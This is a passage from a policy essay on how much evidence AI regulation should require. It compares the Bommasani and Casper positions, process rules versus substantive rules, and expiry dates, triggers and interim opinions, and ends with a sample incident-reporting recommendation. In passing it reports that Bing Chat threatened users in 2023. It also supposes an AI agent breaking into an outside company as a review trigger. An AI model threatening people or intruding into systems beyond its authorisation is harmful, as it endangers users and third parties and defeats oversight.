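Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024) that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Their best argument is that a major law aimed at a poorly understood danger may do more harm than good. They point out that no solid evidence supports the compute thresholds in American and European rules. In the meantime, they call for more transparency, early warning systems and the reporting of harm after release.

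Casper and colleagues reply that high standards of evidence can prevent the evidence from being gathered. A legislature that refuses to require incident reports until somebody proves that incidents are common will not get the reports that could prove it. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Some dangers produce no evidence until it is too late to prevent harm. Nine successful launches preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and engineers who looked only at that record had reason to think the shuttle was safe.

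Casper and colleagues draw their strongest evidence from history. For years, tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare his words with a 2024 letter by members of Congress against California's AI bill and find the two hard to tell apart. The resemblance is a warning that people can misuse such arguments, but it does not show that the argument about AI is wrong, since people can also ask for evidence sincerely.

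Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to AI or technology companies. The signatories later added a note saying that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. A review body should insist on fuller disclosure but still judge the argument on its merits.

The most useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information at a much lower cost. They list 15 process measures, including model registration,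 incident reports and whistleblower protection. Their February 2025 review found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added several at state level.

Developers object that 15 new duties would be a heavy burden and could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding duties, such as risk assessments. They add that if stricter rules followed, it would be because the new information had persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer to the worry about stricter regulation, but their claim about cost is too general. Their list also includes independent risk assessment, and if that delays a release by four weeks, a process rule could cost $2 billion a year.

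By June 2025 the two sides had moved much closer. Several people who signed the 2024 statement helped write the California report on frontier AI policy (Bommasani et al.), which cites Casper's paper and recommends policies that generate evidence. The report also describes the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report. A government that acts early may adopt useless rules, while one that waits may be too late to prevent harm.

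The California report accepts prediction as evidence because nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do terrible damage. It gives two historical examples. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. Experts also wrote about weak computer security years before 1988, when the Morris worm, a graduate student's program, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of machines on the internet in a day. By then, the report argues, early design choices had made the weaknesses hard to remove.

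Some commenters on a draft objected that AI companies have been much more open about safety than tobacco or oil companies were. The final version says it does not assume the three industries have the same motives. A more serious problem is that the tobacco and oil examples are both warnings that came true. To learn how far to trust early predictions, a review body would also need to study warnings that proved wrong and what governments spent on them.

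Researchers still disagree about how to treat expensive restrictions on dangers nobody has yet observed. Bommasani and colleagues recommend concentrating on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for old problems. But Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of marginal risk will be partly speculative, so a legislature that waited for certainty would never act.

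A review body could resolve much of this by requiring more evidence for rules that are more expensive or harder to reverse. The $5 million reporting duty would need a plausible account of how the reports would help. A four-week delay to every release would need credible estimates that it would cut the annual risk by more than the break-even figure. A permanent ban on a type of training would need even stronger evidence, because nobody could later observe what developers would have achieved without the ban.

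### Rules for a fast-moving industry

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of AI models' capabilities. From 2024 to mid-2026, the lead on that index changed hands about every seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times during a field trial as long as the two-year one in Gujarat. A finding about how to test one model could be out of date before the body published it.

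Slow studies are still worthwhile if they examine things that change more slowly than the models. One good subject is who chooses and pays the auditor, because the conflict of interest will be much the same whichever model leads. For questions that need faster answers, a government has three main options.

A legislature can adopt provisional rules with expiry dates. It might require release audits for three years and have the review body report on them after 30 months. Lawmakers then have to look at the evidence, and a rule that achieved nothing expires unless someone defends it. But developers may do the minimum until the rule expires, and a busy legislature may let a useful rule lapse by accident. An expensive restriction should end unless lawmakers renew it, while a cheap reporting duty should continue unless they repeal it.

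**Preset triggers** start a review when a specified event occurs. A review might start when an agent breaks into an outside company, or when developers detect fewer than half of unannounced drills within a day. The 2024 statement proposes a broader "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a new model capability, with candidate policy responses. People who disagree about how soon AI will reach that capability can still agree on how to respond when it does.

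The EU AI Act similarly lets its scientific panel issue an alert about a model that may pose systemic risk, even if the model falls below the compute threshold. Such alerts partly make up for the main weakness of triggers, that nobody can list every danger in advance. A trigger should open a review rather than change the rule automatically, because otherwise a single false alarm could impose a costly restriction.

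How soon a review leads to a rule change depends on who has the power to make it. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law gives regulators direct rulemaking authority, whereas California relies on recommendations to the legislature for updating definitions. Goodwin reports that the California Department of Technology must make those recommendations every year. New York can probably correct an outdated definition faster, but California leaves the decision to elected legislators.

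**Quick interim opinions** give rule-makers the body's best judgement within weeks, on the understanding that it may change. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the body might reasonably have assumed in an opinion written in late July 2026 that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the breach. It would have had to correct this after the state's testimony in August, and legislators who had read only the first version could have gone on believing that California's law covered such incidents.

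Each interim opinion should include a confidence grade and the date of the next revision. The review body should keep a public list of corrections and send each one to everyone who received the original opinion. Rule-makers should use interim opinions only for steps they can easily reverse.

| Option | Speed | Main danger | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional rule with an expiry date | Takes effect as soon as lawmakers adopt it, with a decision on renewal years later | Developers wait for it to end, or a good rule lapses | Expensive restrictions with weak evidence |
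| Preset trigger | Starts a review within days of the event | Misses dangers that nobody foresaw | Foreseeable changes in what models can do |
| Interim opinion | Weeks | People remember the first version and miss the correction | Advice after an incident, on reversible steps |

These options work well together. A provisional audit rule could include a trigger for an early review, and the body could give an interim opinion when the trigger is met.

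### A specimen recommendation

The evidence available in December 2026 would support modest advice on incident reporting. In the replay of the Hugging Face breach, the start date of the reporting period mattered more than its length. The body could therefore advise legislatures to settle when the period starts before debating whether it should last three days or fifteen. It might recommend that the period start when anyone responsible for monitoring a model has the relevant facts, whether or not senior managers know.

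The grade would be "very low" because the advice is based on one incident and largely on OpenAI's own account of the dates. The burden would depend on how many similar alerts developers see in an ordinary month, so the body would request that figure first. Two members might dissent because they expect officials to receive hundreds of false alarms.

Since the change would be easy to reverse, the body could still recommend trying it for two years. It would say in advance that it would advise repeal if fewer than one report in 50 gave officials or the developer a reason to act.
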